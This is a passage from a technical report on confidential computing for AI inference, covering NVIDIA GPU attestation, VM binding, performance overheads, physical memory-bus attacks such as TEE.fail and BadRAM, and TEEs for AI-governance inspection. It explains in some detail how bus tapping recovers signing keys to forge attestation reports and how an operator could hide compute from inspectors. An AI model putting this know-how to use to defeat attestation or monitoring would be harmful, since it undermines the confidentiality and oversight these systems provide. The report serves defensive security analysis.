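2. The NVIDIA driver in the confidential VM supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The security processor checks the first part of this firmware and starts it.
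3. The first part loads the remaining firmware, checks it and runs it.

The driver passes this firmware to the GPU through memory that the host can write to. If the host alters the firmware on the way, the signature check fails.

NVIDIA gives each GPU a permanent device identity key during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. At start-up the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs a certificate for that key with its identity key. Altered firmware would produce a different attestation key. Shen and Qin suggested this design for AMD's future chips. As with Intel's certification key, a thief who extracted the identity key could certify any attestation key until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked the GPU's certificate.

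### The session with the driver

The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted channels with them. The host carries their messages but cannot work out the secret. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from the secret, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU, each direction of data transfer and different levels of software.

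Like a network card, the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so data reaches it through shared pages, called bounce buffers. To send a prompt, software in the VM encrypts it in private memory and copies the ciphertext into a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into the protected region. Answers return the same way. Applications need no changes because NVIDIA's software handles the encryption and copying.

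The encryption method, AES-GCM, gives each message a tag that depends on the key, the contents and a counter. The sender and receiver each keep their own count. If the host records message 7 and sends it to the GPU again later, the GPU's counter will be higher, so the tag will not match and decryption will fail.

### What the host can still reach

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space from the host, 4 bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 locations. Some registers must stay open so that the host can manage the GPU, but NVIDIA does not document what most of them do, so the researchers could not tell whether the registers still readable reveal anything sensitive.

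Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port, and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. It switches off the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. Developers need those counters to tune their software, so NVIDIA offers a development mode that restores them and leaves the encryption on. A verifier should refuse a GPU in development mode, even though its traffic is still encrypted.

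### Checking the GPU against NVIDIA's reference values

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) and Gu and colleagues describe the same procedure for checking a Hopper GPU. A verifier, usually a program in the confidential VM, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration.

The verifier first checks a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because the driver supplies part of the chain and a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

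The report identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions and compares every measurement with them. If all the measurements match, the VM can mark the GPU as ready for use.

An old release with a known flaw will still match the reference values published for it, so the verifier must also require a minimum version, as it does for AMD's processor firmware. NVIDIA supplies the certificates, the revocation responses and the reference values, so a verifier cannot check any of them against an independent source.

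### Tying the GPU to one confidential VM

A valid GPU report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware exists somewhere. None of the report fields that Gu and colleagues describe identifies the VM that will use the GPU. The random number proves that the report is fresh, but a dishonest operator can forward the number to a GPU in another building and return that GPU's genuine report. Chuang and colleagues exploited this missing link between GPU and VM in their demonstration, which used GPU evidence from another computer.

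To close the gap, a trustworthy program in the VM has to check the same GPU that will receive the prompts. A sound design could work as follows:

1. The VM's launch measurement covers the driver and the program that checks the GPU.
2. The program requests the report from the GPU with which the driver shares its session keys, and refuses to continue if the check fails.
3. The VM puts a hash of the GPU's report and of its own public key into the 64 bytes that the guest supplies for the processor's report.
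4. The user checks the processor's report and encrypts the prompt to that public key.

The user then has a chain from the public key to the VM's code and from that code to the GPU. Several published systems use parts of this arrangement. The inference node in *OpenPcc* commits its public key to a single token covering both the processor and the GPU. Schambach and colleagues put the program that requests the GPU check inside the VM's measured kernel. In their system, a separate service releases secrets only after receiving both reports.

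A signature on a package containing the two reports proves that somebody submitted both, but the reports could still come from different machines. The user has to rely on the VM's measured code to establish where the GPU's report came from.

### Why the processor remains the anchor

The binding therefore depends on the processor's report. If an attacker can forge that report, nothing reliable connects the GPU to the user's prompt. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a processor that supports confidential VMs, and Asad, McClurg and Andrade call that processor the mode's "attestation trust anchor".

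The processor also protects the data before the GPU receives it. The VM holds the unencrypted prompt and the GPU's session keys, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

The GPU's evidence is also of little use for verifying deployment integrity without evidence from the VM. It covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, but not the model weights or programs that the VM later loads onto the GPU. A verifier can determine which weights the VM sent only through the VM's measured software.

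Another design could remove the processor from the trusted computing base for confidentiality. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an accelerator that obtains the decryption keys itself, so the processor only forwards data it cannot decrypt. NVIDIA's design needs two protected environments because software on the processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU.

### What outside researchers could establish

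Much of NVIDIA's design is closed, and the company's public documents leave out many details. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, published an analysis of the design in July 2025 and later revised it. They passed a single H100 through to a confidential VM on an AMD server, modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to record the traffic between the VM and the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

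They identified six paths that data takes across the untrusted connection:

| Path | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The driver encrypts commands but leaves their queue positions and other details readable. The host may be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents are encrypted, but the timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
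| Reports of memory errors | The contents are encrypted, but the host can see when an error occurs |
| Automatic movement of memory between processor and GPU | Most of it is protected. The host can alter a set-up queue, although signatures should stop it from adding commands |
| Wiping of GPU memory | The host can read the commands but cannot change them. It can tamper with the signals that a wipe has finished |
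| CUDA, the software that runs programs on the GPU | Unknown, because the relevant code is closed |

The exposed details reveal patterns of activity and in some cases might let the host interfere with the GPU's work. The researchers did not recover any prompts or weights from them. They reported the findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it encrypt the remaining details and hide the differences in timing.

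The unknown path matters most for confidential inference because CUDA carries the prompts and weights. The researchers saw CUDA fetch session keys and call an encryption library, and reasoned that it must use them to protect this data. However, they could not trace the data itself.

Two performance studies from 2026 give some support to this inference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, monitored the VM's decryption routine while a GPU sent back 8.25 gibibytes of data. They counted 8.44 gibibytes passing through the routine. When Yin and Wang switched off the processor's hardware support for encryption, the transfer rate fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes a second. Large transfers therefore seem to be encrypted. Neither experiment shows how CUDA protects smaller items, such as the instructions that tell a GPU program which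 data to use.

The analysis also did not establish which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents identify different ones. Gu and colleagues consider this unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the protected boundary, but it means an outsider cannot list everything the report depends on.

### Driver flaws in 2026

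The NVIDIA driver belongs to the trusted computing base because it holds the session keys, and it is a large program with ordinary bugs. In May 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24187, a flaw in its Linux driver that lets the driver keep using memory after releasing it. The UAE Cyber Security Council rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and warns that an attacker might gain higher privileges and run code. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists 595.71.05 as the first fixed version in the newest affected branch.

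The flaw is not specific to confidential mode. A customer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, describes the attack as local, which means the attacker must already be able to run code on the system. In a confidential deployment, the most likely attacker is therefore a compromised program inside the VM, not the host. Installing the fix changes the VM's software, so users may need new reference values for the VM as well as the GPU.

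NVIDIA has also made the mode more secure. Earlier drivers signed memory-wiping commands with a key they also used for other work, while newer drivers have a separate key for this. Gu and colleagues found a second new key that the driver did not yet use, and suggest that NVIDIA may intend to encrypt the commands with it.

### When a model spans several GPUs

Many models are too large for one GPU, so operators divide them among several. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection, often through switch chips called NVSwitches.

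On Hopper, an operator has to assign all eight GPUs and four switches in a server to one confidential VM. The GPUs encrypt the data they exchange with the CPU but not the data they exchange with each other, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. Assigning all the GPUs and switches to one VM keeps other customers off the NVLink connections between GPUs, but someone who taps those connections or takes over a switch could read or alter the intermediate results.

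Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, but support arrived in stages. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) still listed the B200 only for VMs with a single GPU. By mid-2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with encrypted links. Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs at once on a B300 server. Each VM had its own pair of GPUs, and both used the same set of switches.

Sharing the switches makes a VM depend on Fabric Manager, host software that decides which GPUs can communicate and programs the switches' routes. The VM can check each of its GPUs and whether the links appear healthy, but Yin and Wang report that it cannot verify Fabric Manager or the routes. NVLink encryption should limit what a wrongly routed message reveals, but the host still controls a component that affects the VM's data and does not appear in any attestation report.

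Larger systems extend the boundary further. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. In the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocked direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so a model that spans several such servers has to send its data through the CPUs.

### Other ways to protect an accelerator

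A provider can attach an accelerator with no protection of its own to a confidential VM and use the processor or hypervisor to ensure that only that VM can reach it. This approach works with a wider range of chips, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is "not airtight" because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The provider also has to isolate the accelerator's memory and disable its debugging features by other means. Users must trust that the provider has done this, because the accelerator cannot attest to its own state.

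A newer standard, TDISP, would let a VM admit a device into its protected boundary. The processor and the device authenticate their connection with SPDM and encrypt PCIe traffic in hardware. Once the VM accepts the device's evidence, the device can read and write the VM's private memory without bounce buffers. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

TDISP should be faster than bounce buffers, and developers would no longer have to identify every piece of data that needs encryption, the requirement that led to the gaps in the table above. But the VM has to trust the GPU more. With bounce buffers, a compromised GPU can read only what the VM sends it, whereas one that the VM has admitted through TDISP might also read or change the VM's private memory, including keys the GPU never needed.

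The software was still incomplete in 2026. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February, but NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the relevant standards.

Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD SEV-SNP with TPUs, Google's own accelerators. According to *OpenPcc*, Google provides its own attestation but publishes neither the source code nor the binaries. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the software that a measurement identifies. *OpenPcc* also objects that Google runs both the service and the root of trust for the TPUs, although its comparison table rates the two as fully separate. AMD supplies an independent root of trust for the processor, but users must rely on Google alone for the TPUs.

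| Approach | How data reaches the accelerator | Who vouches for the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential mode in 2026 | Encrypted by software, through bounce buffers | NVIDIA |
| Unprotected accelerator | Unencrypted, over a connection reserved for the VM | The provider |
| TDISP | Directly, over a connection encrypted in hardware | The device's manufacturer |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google has not published enough to check | Google |

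### What the protection costs on Blackwell

Operators are unlikely to enable a protection that halves the number of users each server can handle. Asad and Grunseid measured confidential computing's effect on performance using a server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test with and without the protection on the same hardware, disks and model files.

| Model and settings | GPUs | Loss of speed |
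|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model and settings | 8 | About 3% |
| The same model, but only 256 tokens out | 8 | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with patched SGLang, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 1 | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B with standard SGLang | 1 | 34–39% |
| Training two models of about 40 billion parameters | 8 | 11–13% |

Arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of the normal rate. The slowdown comes from communication, both between the CPU and the GPU and between GPUs.

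Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. Each step, which produces one token per request, can involve many such instructions. Asad and Grunseid tested Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM, another program for serving models, which issued about 185 instructions per step:

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this increase by recording many instructions as a single unit, called a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, doing so reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

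The high figure for Qwen3-8B has a different cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the copy makes SGLang wait, so the GPU sits idle. A patch that moves the copy to a separate thread removes nearly all of this loss.

With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink reduces the bandwidth between them by about 10–18%. The effect is greatest while the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs exchange the most data then. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens, so MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its speed on short answers but far less on long ones. Four GPUs slowed down less than eight because they exchanged less data, and they kept 94% of their unencrypted speed.

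Other studies found higher overheads with ordinary settings. Yin and Wang ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with vLLM and 128 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced its speed by 21%, and changing one setting cut the loss to 9%. They mostly did single runs because their time on the machine was limited. Schambach and colleagues measured an overhead of 35–63% for a small Llama model on an H200, with the lower figure for larger batches.

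Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, so both pairs have a commercial interest in showing that the performance loss is manageable. Their paired tests and published settings make the results easier to check. The main obstacle for an operator is that the low figures require software patches that the standard serving programs did not yet include. An operator who tests the default settings could see a performance loss of more than a third and decide to leave the protection off. Applying the patches solves that problem but adds code to the confidential VM that anyone relying on the service must also examine.

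## Physical access to the server and proof of where it stands

Anyone who can open a server's case can reach the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt the data on those wires, so a thief who removes a module and reads it gets only ciphertext. But AMD and Intel do not promise to protect a confidential VM from someone who attaches equipment to the bus while the server is running.

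### What the vendors exclude

Asad and colleagues list the physical attacks that fall outside AMD's threat model, including tapping the memory bus, disturbing the processor's voltage and opening the chip's package. Intel (2025) takes the same position, describing its memory encryption as offering "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. It notes that it published these limits in 2021.

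The company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the server too, so this exclusion requires a customer to assume that the cloud provider might install malicious software but would never send a technician to tap a server.

This makes some sense, because an outside hacker or a corrupt administrator can take over many hypervisors remotely, whereas a physical attacker has to get past cameras and locked cages and then work on one machine at a time. But these obstacles do little to stop a company that decides to spy on its own customers, since it controls the cameras and cages.

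The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to excluding physical attacks, arguing that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to guard against. The disagreement is partly about what customers have been led to expect. KU Leuven, a Belgian university whose researchers broke both AMD's and Intel's protections, describes the technologies as designed to shield data even from the cloud provider. AMD and Intel promise only protection from the provider's software.

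### Why the same data gives the same ciphertext

Intel's early SGX processors for personal computers had stronger memory encryption. The encryption of each block of memory included a counter that increased with every write, so writing the same data twice gave two different ciphertexts. If an attacker put back an old ciphertext, it would fail the processor's check because the counter had since increased.

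The processor kept most of these counters in ordinary memory, so it needed more counters to protect them, and so on up to a value stored on the chip. More memory requires more layers. Suppose, as an illustration, that each data block is 64 bytes and each block of counters covers eight blocks in the layer below:

- 512 megabytes contain 2²³ data blocks, which need 8 layers, since 8⁸ = 2²⁴.
- 1 terabyte contains 2³⁴ data blocks, which need 12 layers, since 8¹² = 2³⁶.

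Every layer can add another memory access to a read or write, and the counters take up space. Intel gave up this protection on its server chips to encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, according to Chuang and colleagues. Confidential VMs need the larger amount because they contain a whole operating system and its programs.

Current server chips from both companies use a simpler method, AES-XTS:

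ciphertext = E(data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here E is encryption with a secret key, T is a value computed from the memory address, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The encryption is deterministic because nothing in the formula changes over time. AMD's ciphertext hiding hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone tapping the bus.

Repeated ciphertext can reveal a signing key. AMD and Intel use ECDSA signatures for attestation. To make each signature, a program chooses a secret number k and processes it in small chunks. With 4-bit chunks, it prepares a table of 16 values and selects one for each chunk. A constant-time program reads the whole table every time, so the addresses it reads don't reveal its choice. But it then writes the selected value to memory, and the same value gives the same ciphertext each time. Someone watching the bus can match these ciphertexts to the 16 table entries,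 recover k chunk by chunk, and use it to calculate the signing key.

The private key d then follows from the signature's two public parts, r and s, and the hash of the signed message, z:

d = (s × k − z) / r

The division is modulo a public number. A single signature is enough, because anyone who knows k can solve for d.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues published the TEE.fail attack in October 2025 and presented it as a poster at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They built their bus-tapping equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. They say a hobbyist could do the same. TEE.fail was the first such attack on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

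The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which the operator already has. The attack takes three minutes, according to a press account that Schneier quotes.

The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an up-to-date Intel server with a fifth-generation Xeon processor. With that key they could forge reports on any computer, and they tested what this would allow in real deployments.

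BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could read its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

Phala's dstack is a toolkit for running software containers in TDX, and the attack broke TDX's guarantees for every application that relied on it. The two applications that passed NVIDIA's attestation with another computer's GPU evidence both ran on dstack, and one was a front end for a language model. A user who checked the evidence would have found nothing wrong, even though the operator could read the prompts or change the model.

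In the attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on confidential data, the researchers took a private key directly from the application's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key that all of the network's validators share. They did not use a forged report, so better protection for Intel's attestation programs would not solve the problem. On an AI server, the keys that decrypt prompts and model weights also pass through memory.

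On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding on. They do not report extracting AMD's report-signing key, so they have shown that an attacker can steal secrets from AMD guests, but not that one can forge reports.

### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

The BadRAM attack of December 2024 relied on a memory module that misreported its size. SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost less than $10 and let researchers alter and replay ciphertext, change AMD's Reverse Map Table and bypass attestation.

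AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists the Milan and Genoa processor families as affected. The attacker may not need to open the case, because software with administrator rights can change the reported size of memory modules that do not lock it. AMD recommends using modules that do, in addition to the start-up check for duplicate addresses. The ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE bit in the attestation report shows that the check finished and found no duplicates.

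AMD tells users to check the same bit for the firmware flaw it disclosed in August 2026, so the bit alone may not show which of the two fixes a server has.

Battering RAM gets around the start-up check. Researchers at KU Leuven, working with the University of Birmingham, built a circuit board for less than €50 that sits between the processor and the memory. It can behave normally while the server starts and redirect memory accesses later. They used it to attack both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and the university says the attack leaves no trace.

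WireTap, the predecessor of TEE.fail, came from some of the same researchers. It only reads the bus, using equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, and that an attacker could use such a key against the Phala and Secret networks.

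| Attack | What it does | Demonstrated targets | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Makes a module misreport its size | AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware check at start-up |
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory accesses while the server runs | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | None from AMD; Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer chips |
| WireTap | Reads the bus | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | None |
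| TEE.fail | Reads the bus | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | None |

### Why an update cannot fix the encryption

AMD declined to fix either of the 2025 attacks that affected its chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) say the attacks are outside the threat model. Intel's reply to Chuang and colleagues lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned and keeps physical attacks out of scope. Intel also decided not to issue a CVE (a public identifier for a security flaw) for the two earlier attacks.

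The threat model does not fully explain these decisions. AMD fixed the August 2026 firmware flaw even though it considered that attack out of scope too, seemingly because a firmware update could help. The memory encryption engine, however, is a circuit in the processor, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change it. Restoring the counters would require new hardware and a way to limit their overhead.

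Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that adds a cryptographic check to the contents of memory, which can detect some of the changes Battering RAM makes by redirecting memory accesses. This mode does not stop TEE.fail, because that attack only reads the bus.

Software could hide some repetition. According to a press report quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's article, the researchers suggest pairing every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter before encryption. The counter makes each ciphertext different but doubles the memory needed. This could be practical for a few keys, but doing it for everything the VM handles would use a lot of extra memory.

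When a vulnerability has no fix, a verifier can't use its normal defence of requiring a newer firmware version, so it needs evidence about who has physical access to the server.

### Lists of known chips

A verifier can accept reports only from processors that somebody has confirmed are in a secure building. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. On AMD servers, the verifier can recognize a processor by the chip's identity number in the report.

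A list of the provider's chips helps because an attacker may not need physical access to the provider's server. Suppose the provider is honest and guards its servers well, but the user's software accepts any genuine Intel processor. An attacker could buy a Xeon, extract its key at home and divert the user's connection to their own machine. The user's software would accept the forged report, but a verifier with the list would reject it because the report's certificate would identify the attacker's chip.

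Whoever compiles the list joins the trusted computing base. The maintainer must know where each chip is and take it off the list when it leaves the building. If a previous owner extracted a chip's key before the chip was listed, a verifier that relies on the list will accept reports forged with that key.

Chip lists also conflict with AMD's VLEK, because a report signed with that provider-wide key ties a guest to a provider but not to a particular machine.

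### Proof that a server is in a data centre

Another option is to have the data centre's owner vouch for the server. Rezabek and colleagues write that ordinary attestation certifies what code is running but not where. A genomics company may know that a reputable cloud hosts its confidential VMs, but its customers cannot confirm this cryptographically.

Their Proof of Cloud combines Intel's signature with evidence from the server's trusted platform module (TPM). When a customer rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor, the process works as follows:

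1. The provider issues a certificate for the TPM in a server at its data centre.
2. As the server starts, Intel's measured-launch technology records the host's firmware, kernel and virtual-TPM program in the physical TPM.
3. The physical TPM lets the virtual TPM use its signing key only if those measurements match the expected values.
4. The confidential VM includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX report.
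5. The verifier sends a random number, receives both sets of evidence and checks that the number, key and measurements agree.

These links are meant to stop a "mix-and-match" attack, in which an operator runs the VM on a server at home and forwards its TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. Without them, each piece of evidence would look valid on its own.

Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and prove within a formal model that it resists relay attacks. The formal proof assumes that the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures, an assumption that TEE.fail undermines. Someone with a key from another Intel machine might forge the TDX report and rent a cloud server to supply the TPM evidence. Checking the location proof against a chip list would help, because the forged report would still identify the wrong chip.

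The guarantee is weaker in an ordinary cloud VM, where the provider both operates and certifies the virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the result then depends on the provider's integrity. They consider this reasonable because a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. If the location evidence fails, users still have the ordinary TEE's guarantees.

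AMD's attestation report lacks the run-time registers that the method needs, so the prototype supports only Intel.

A location proof puts the cloud provider back into the trusted computing base, because users must trust it to guard the building and issue the certificates. They still don't have to trust the provider's hypervisor to keep their data confidential. Users who already trust the provider with the hardware mainly gain a way to check which provider it is.

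### Tamper-resistant enclosures and the supply chain

Hardware security modules, which banks use to protect keys, can have cases that detect tampering and erase the keys. In a comment on Schneier's article, Rob Stubbs argues that protecting a whole server from physical attack would require similar mechanisms. A server is harder to seal than a small module because it needs strong cooling and technicians regularly replace its parts. Users would also have to trust the enclosure's manufacturer and anyone authorised to open it.

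Soldering memory to the motherboard would make tapping harder, though an attacker could still try to clip a device onto the chips. Another commenter points out that a remote user has no reasonable way to confirm that a server uses soldered memory. Memory inside the processor's package, as on NVIDIA's GPUs, would be even harder to reach, but it limits how much memory a server can have and prevents upgrades.

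None of these measures helps if the server arrives compromised. Rezabek and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the machine before it reaches the trusted data centre, and that the operator clears sensitive keys when the machine leaves. BadRAM shows that the earlier tampering can be minor, since the attack needs access to a memory module only once.

An operator can reduce this risk by buying locked modules from known suppliers, recording serial numbers, and inspecting servers on delivery and after repairs. These checks depend on the suppliers, shippers, repair firms and inspectors, and reveal little about the inside of a chip.

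| Remedy | Who joins the trusted computing base | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of known chips | Whoever inspects the chips and maintains the list | Keys stolen before a chip joined the list |
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud provider as certifier, and the TPM's manufacturer | Physical attacks by the provider |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | The enclosure's manufacturer and anyone authorised to open it | Tampering before someone seals it |
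| Supply-chain checks | Suppliers, shippers, repair firms and inspectors | Flaws or backdoors inside the chips |

### A large cloud

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is most reasonable for a business that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The provider has a reputation to protect and gains little from tapping one customer's server. Its guards and cameras also make an attack by a single employee harder. The business should still confirm that the chip belongs to that provider, so that someone with a stolen key cannot pose as the provider from elsewhere.

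KU Leuven names two groups who might still get physical access to the server: data-centre maintenance staff and governments conducting large-scale surveillance. A provider's commercial incentives are a weak defence against a government that can compel the provider to cooperate. A customer worried about this might choose a data centre in another country or keep its most sensitive work on its own premises.

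### An anonymous host

Some networks pay anyone with suitable hardware to run confidential VMs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, Targon, whose hardware providers are anonymous and unverified. The company behind it, Manifold Labs, sends each provider an encrypted VM. A key server releases the disk key only after Intel's attestation service has verified the TDX report and the measurements match the expected values.

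The key server then ties the VM to the provider's internet address and refuses requests from any other address. The VM attests again roughly every 72 minutes, and each new report includes a fresh random number and the GPU's evidence. These checks make it harder to copy the VM to another machine or replay an old report.

Checking the server's internet address and the processor's measurements does not stop the owner from tapping the memory bus. The address identifies a network connection but does not show which building the server is in, and a device that only reads the bus changes nothing that the processor measures. An owner who extracted the server's certification key could keep sending forged reports from the registered address. Targon uses fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and Intel lists both as affected by TEE.fail.

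Two Intel employees co-wrote the paper, which presents TDX as a way to protect workloads from the hardware's owner. But according to Intel's security guidance, the company's memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access. The guidance is the better basis for deciding what to send to such a network. TDX still makes spying harder for a host who relies only on software, but model weights worth millions of dollars would easily justify spending $1,000 on equipment for a physical attack.

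Chuang and colleagues report that deployments seem to have moved towards location checks after their disclosure, and that several blockchain projects were implementing location checks or chip lists. This improves security but gives up much of the original idea, because a network that accepts only servers in approved data centres is no longer open to anyone with a machine at home.

### An operator under inspection

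Confidential computing could also help verify compliance with AI agreements. A government or company might promise to run only approved models, and inspectors could use attestation to check this without seeing users' prompts. But the party under inspection would own the building and servers, and it may have the resources of a state.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, says that extracting keys from the memory bus is relatively easy for such an opponent. Proof of Cloud would not help, because the data centre's owner, whom the inspectors distrust, issues the certificates, and they would show only that the server is in that owner's building.

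A chip list could work only if the inspectors examined the chips before installation and the operator could not tap them afterwards. That would require tamper-evident seals, repeated visits and supervised repairs. The inspectors would then be part of the trusted computing base, and the operator would need assurance that they were not planting their own devices.

The chip manufacturer is also harder to trust than in commercial use. A state might pressure a manufacturer in its own country to certify false keys or add a backdoor, so Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable. Physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny variations in manufacturing, might reduce dependence on manufacturer-generated keys.

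Even honest reports from every approved VM would not show what else the operator runs. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose operator hides 1% of the capacity. To reach 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in one proposed treaty, those 100 GPUs would need:

10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Inspectors would have to look for the hidden work in other ways, such as metering electricity and network traffic or rerunning a random sample of the declared work.

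Gloria Z concludes that current TEEs are unacceptably vulnerable for this purpose, but thinks the problems can be fixed. Fixing the memory bus problem means replacing the processors. Until then, inspectors checking an agreement on existing servers would have to physically keep the operator away from the hardware, and the attestation would be only as reliable as the seals they used.

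## Software inside the virtual machine, from source code to model weights

A processor runs whatever software the operator loads, even if the hardware has no flaws and the building is well guarded. Nearly all the software in a confidential VM belongs to the trusted computing base, because some of it reads the prompt unencrypted and most of the rest could interfere with the programs that do.

### What runs inside

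A typical inference VM contains the following layers, although the details vary between services.

| Layer | What it does | What usually covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Starts the guest's operating system | The launch measurement |
| Privileged security layer (on some clouds) | Has more power than the kernel and may run a virtual trusted platform module (TPM) | The launch measurement |
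| Linux kernel and start-up files | Manage memory, devices and programs | The launch measurement or the virtual TPM |
| GPU driver | Holds the session keys and encrypts data for the GPU | A hash of the disk |
| Container system | Starts the other programs from packaged images | A hash of the disk |
| Request proxy | Decrypts prompts and encrypts answers | A hash of its container image |
| Inference server | Runs the model | A hash of its container image |
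| Weights and settings | Determine the answers | Nothing, unless measured code checks them |

Linux passed 40 million lines of source code in early 2025, although much of that is drivers a given guest never uses. By comparison, the seL4 kernel, which researchers proved correct in 2009, had about 8,700 lines of C. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that treating the whole virtual machine as the protected environment exposes the operating system and its services to attacks that a leaner design could avoid.

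On Microsoft's Azure, the cloud provider supplies the privileged layer, the paravisor. It starts before the customer's kernel, so the launch measurement identifies Microsoft's code. The kernel is recorded only in a virtual TPM, which the paravisor also runs. Users therefore rely on the cloud provider's software to learn which kernel is running, even though the provider's hypervisor is outside the trusted computing base.

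### Bringing later items under the measurement

After launch, the virtual machine loads the GPU driver, inference server, libraries and weights from storage that the host controls. Operators have three main ways to tie them to the attestation report.

The first is a verified disk. Linux has a feature called dm-verity for checking read-only disks. Whoever builds the disk hashes every 4-kilobyte block, packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until one block remains. Each block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so a 10-gibibyte disk needs four layers of them:

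2,621,440 data blocks → 20,480 → 160 → 2 → 1

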